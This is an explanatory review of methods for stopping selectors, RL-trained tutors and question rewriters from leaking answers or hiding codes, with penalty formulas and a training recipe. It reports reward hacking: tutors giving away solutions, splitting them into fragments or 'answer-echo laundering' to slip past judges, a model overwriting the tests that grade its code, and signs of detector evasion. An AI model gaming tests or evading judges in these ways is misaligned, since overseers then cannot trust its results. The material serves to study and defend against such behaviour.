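A selector that relies on a code tends to leave real evidence behind. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses this by adding an opponent that predicts the label from the words the selector left out. The opponent trains to succeed, and the selector trains to make it fail. The selector's extra loss is

max( reader's loss − opponent's loss + h, 0 )

This is zero once the opponent's loss exceeds the reader's by the margin h. The table shows the effect on the selector that also receives a predicted label. That selector had been the most prone to using codes. All figures are percentages.

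| Task | Measure | No opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on a beer's appearance | Reader's accuracy | 87.0 | 85.3 |
| | Accuracy from the unselected words | 85.8 | 73.6 |
| Full beer reviews | Reader's accuracy | 87.1 | 86.2 |
| | Selected words that people also marked | 68.4 | 85.7 |
| Relation between two words in a sentence | Reader's accuracy | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| | Accuracy from the unselected words | 56.6 | 29.1 |

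Adding the opponent lowered the reader's score by at most 1.7 points and brought much more of the evidence into the selection. But a selector could still show most of the evidence and signal the answer through the other words it selects. The method also needs a clear set of unselected words, which doesn't exist when a rewriter writes its own text.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang et al., 2019) uses a rival selector instead. For the label "positive", one selector picks words from positive reviews and its rival picks words from negative reviews. Both are trained to make a third model classify their words as coming from a positive review. If the first selector always picks a full stop to signal "positive", its rival can do the same, because negative reviews contain full stops too. The third model then learns nothing from full stops, so the first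 selector gets no reward for using them as a code.

Under simplifying assumptions, the rival's best strategy is to show each word at the rate

min( honest selector's rate, word's frequency in negative reviews )

Suppose "delicious" appears in 30 percent of positive reviews and 5 percent of negative ones. An honest selector that always picks the word when it appears can show it for 30 percent of positive reviews, but the rival can show it for only 5 percent of negative ones. If there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a selection of "delicious" is 86 percent likely to be genuine.

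Chang and colleagues compared the selected words with those that people had marked. On book reviews, 68.7 percent matched, compared with 55.1 percent for an older selector without a rival. On electronics reviews, the figures were 70.0 and 49.7 percent. The new selector did worse than the older one on comments about a beer's aroma, at 50.3 percent compared with 70.5. They attribute this to passages that mix praise and criticism. These scores measure agreement with people, so they are only indirect evidence that the selected words contain no code. The theory also assumes that words occur independently, so it does not cover codes based on word order.

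The game needs a small set of labels, so it can't be used for most written answers. It also trains selectors to support a given label, so a reader checking a prediction would need to see the selections for every label.

### Penalizing a tutor for giving away the answer

When a model writes free text, the usual remedy is to have another model judge it. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor to help a frozen student model with mathematics. The tutor did not receive the answers, but its base model could solve 66 percent of the problems, compared with 25 percent for the student.

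After each conversation, the student answered the problem eight times with the conversation still in its prompt. The tutor's reward was

r = share of correct answers − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

The judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, checked twice for leaked solutions and twice for poor teaching style, and a single failed check meant rejection. The table shows results on 500 new problems, with a model from another company judging the leaks.

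| Tutor | Rise in the student's success (points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. The smallest penalty removed most of this behavior and lowered student success by 5.3 points. Larger penalties did not steadily improve the results, so differences between neighboring rows may reflect chance variation between training runs. The drop in student success overstates the harm to teaching, because some of the 36.2 points came from students copying answers out of the conversation.

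Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried replacing the whole reward with −1 whenever a judge objected. Leakage fell to 5.3 percent, but student success rose by only 12.6 points, compared with 21.2 points at λ = 1.5, where leakage was nearly the same. This may be because all rejected conversations get the same reward, so the tutor learns nothing from the differences between them.

The judges did not check whether the tutor was right. In the researchers' example of good guidance, a student pressed a calculator's square-root key instead of the squaring key and got 9. The original number was 81, so the correct result is 81², or 6,561. The tutor asked the student to calculate 9² and then praised the answer 81.

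### Testing the student on a different problem

In October 2026, some of the same researchers changed what the reward measures. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, test the student on a new version of the problem and replace everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)". For example, a student who has worked on the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, is tested on 34,034, where the sum is 50. The student can use only its own notes. The reward for an improvement is the share of the possible gain that the student achieved:

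(success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

Stating the answer no longer raises this reward directly, but it does not lower it either. The researchers therefore give the tutor −0.2 instead of its normal reward if a judge finds that it said something false or handed over the solution. The judge counts the solution as handed over if the tutor states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole path and leaves only arithmetic. Phrasing the key step as a question does not exempt the tutor from these rules.

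To see what each part contributes, they trained 4-billion-parameter tutors with one part missing.

| Training setup | Student's gain on new problems | Conversations with a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| No judge conditions | 0.23 | 61% |
| Test on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Tutor's words visible during the test | 0.24 | 13% |

The last row is unreliable because 40 percent of those conversations ran out of space before they ended. In the other rows, the student's gain barely changes while the handover rate doubles, so a reward based on the gain alone could not have taught the tutor to stop handing over answers. This is good evidence that a reward that measures learning still needs a penalty, though it comes from one training run per setup.

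Tutors trained with the full method still gave away many answers. The rate fell from 98 to 32 percent for a 14-billion-parameter tutor and stayed at 9 percent for one with 27 billion. Training also made the largest tutor stop assigning independent work. Each training conversation covers a single problem, so the tutor gets no reward for assigning work that helps the student later. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each training step requires 1,536 judgments and 4,096 student attempts.

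The change of problem could carry over to rewriters that produce hints or explanations. If x′ is a related question with answer y′, the reward becomes

r = log p(y′ | x′, z)

The answer to x is then of little use, but a good explanation of the method still helps. This approach does not work for a rewritten question, because it contains the numbers of the original.

### Penalties and screening with an imperfect judge

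Every judge makes mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes depends on how training handles a flagged output. Training can subtract a penalty from the output's reward or exclude the output from the update. In 2026, researchers compared these two methods on a different form of reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which it could overwrite the tests that graded its code. Without a remedy, it cheated on 79 percent of new problems.

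With a perfect detector, penalties reduced cheating to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9 percent. With imperfect detectors, screening was less reliable. Cheating rose above 20 percent in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Screening removes the reward for a detected cheat but does not discourage cheating, so related behaviors can keep increasing. Penalties hinder learning more because they also push the model away from honest solutions that the detector flags by mistake. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with penalties scored about 2.3 points lower on the programming task than those trained with screening.

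The one penalty run that failed shows how to set a penalty. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points and a wrong honest answer earned 0.5. The penalty of 3 reduced a detected cheat to 0.5 as well. Since the detector missed 10 percent of cheats, cheating earned an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This was still better than an honest failure. A penalty of 4 would have brought the average down to −0.10.

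The same reasoning applies to a rewriter. Let g be the extra reward for leaking instead of clarifying, d the share of leaks the detector catches, and f the share of clarifications it flags by mistake. Leaking stops paying when

λ × (d − f) > g

In the worked example, g was 0.49. The perplexity test caught about 87 percent of leaks and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of legitimate rewrites, so any λ above 0.58 would be enough. If the rewriter then learns a kind of leak that the detector catches only 10 percent of the time, λ has to exceed 7. A penalty that large would make the rewriter avoid any clarification the detector tends to flag.

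### KL terms

Under a standard KL penalty, when the reference model assigns two outputs equal probability, the reward alone determines which one training favors. *GARDO* (2025) describes the same weakness in image generators. Sakana's KL term does better because its comparison model is not given the solution.

As a language model reads a prompt, it also predicts each of the prompt's tokens. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the penalty to changes in those predictions instead of to the model's responses. In three tasks, this kept reward hacking below 3 percent, compared with up to 100 percent under standard training, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to hack partly by changing how it represents the task, and the penalty prevents that change. Of the five premises, the penalty would remove the one that training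 finds the exploit.

It is unclear whether this would work for a rewriter. An answer-shown rewriter has y in its prompt and may copy it without representing the task any differently. The method seems more promising for an answer-blind rewriter that starts out clarifying the problem and only later learns to solve it, but this is an untested guess.

### When the detector becomes part of the reward

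Once a detector affects the reward, training favors leaks that the detector misses. A threshold is the easiest to evade, because the rewriter can do part of the reader's work and stay just below it, as in "What is 47 × 30 plus 47 × 6?" from the crates-of-bottles example.

A judge that reads the text is harder to fool, but models have still managed it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues observed that tutors with little or no penalty gave away answers in fragments, for example by asking for 2 + 3. Macina and colleagues describe "answer-echo laundering", in which the tutor states the answer and asks the student to repeat it. The answer then stays in the student's notes after the tutor's words are gone. Their judge now also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates what the student should write.

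In the programming experiment, one model's responses grew to over 1,000 tokens just as the judge began to flag nearly all of them. The judge was much less accurate on long responses. In the runs where cheating took hold, detector accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. This drop is consistent with the models learning to evade the detector, but there were too few such runs to show that they did.

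Some methods adjust the penalty to reduce this pressure. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) penalizes only outputs whose detector score is above the group average, so a model gains nothing by lowering a score that is already below it. But almost every group has some outputs above its average, so the method penalizes outputs even in groups without leaks. *IR³* (2026) raises the penalty weight λ when measured hacking exceeds a set ceiling and lowers it when measured hacking falls, so λ doesn't have to be guessed in advance. But if the model learns to evade the detector, measured hacking falls and the method lowers the penalty while actual hacking continues.

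The final evaluation needs a separate leak detector, and how that detector defines leakage matters as much as its independence. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked the solution in 29 percent of conversations by the standard of the 2025 tutor study. The same model leaked in 93 percent by the stricter standard of the 2026 study, which also counts naming the method too early. The prompts also differed, so the definition does not account for the whole gap. The tutor trained in the 2025 study leaked in 83 percent of conversations by the 2026 standard, so much of the leakage that remained after training was help that its own judge allowed.

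### A recipe for one question rewriter

A developer who wants to reword arithmetic problems, but leave the calculations to the downstream model, could combine the following steps. No experiment has tested them together, but each addresses a failure seen in one of the experiments.

1. The developer writes down the division of work, with examples. "What is 47 × 36?" is acceptable because it only identifies the operation. "What is 1,410 + 282?" is a leak because the rewriter has done the multiplication.

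2. The rewriter sees only the question, and training repeats each question as few times as possible. The developer removes questions that the readers cannot solve even after a person has clarified them, since only a leak could earn a reward there. Another 600 questions with new numbers stay out of training.

3. Two or three frozen readers from different companies answer each rewrite and may reason first. The reward is the share of correct answers. For long answers that need a likelihood reward, the developer can cap it at the level a good clarification reaches. In the worked example, a cap at a probability of 0.60 gives the clarification and the leak the same reward.

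4. A judge applies the written rule, and the developer sets the penalty from its measured errors. Suppose 200 hand-labeled rewrites show that it catches 80 percent of leaks and wrongly flags 5 percent of clarifications. If clarifications bring the readers to 60 percent accuracy and leaks to 98 percent, g is 0.38 and λ has to exceed 0.51. With λ = 1, leaking starts to pay again if the judge's detection rate falls below 43 percent.

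5. The developer labels a fresh sample by hand every 50 steps to see whether the detection rate is approaching that limit. If it is, the developer goes back to an earlier version of the rewriter and corrects the rule or the judge. Simply raising λ would also punish more clarifications.

6. After training, the developer runs a leakage test on the first 300 of the reserved questions. A judge from a company not involved in training applies the same rule, and a person checks all 300 rewrites. If neither finds a leak, the true rate on such questions is probably below 1 percent. A small model that understands the questions but cannot do the arithmetic also answers both versions, without reasoning. If it does better with the rewrites, the rewriter has probably done some of the calculation.

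7. The results of this test never enter the reward, and the developer does not use them to choose between versions of the rewriter. Picking the version with the best score would be another way of optimizing against the detector. If the rewriter fails, the developer changes the training and uses the other 300 questions for the next test.
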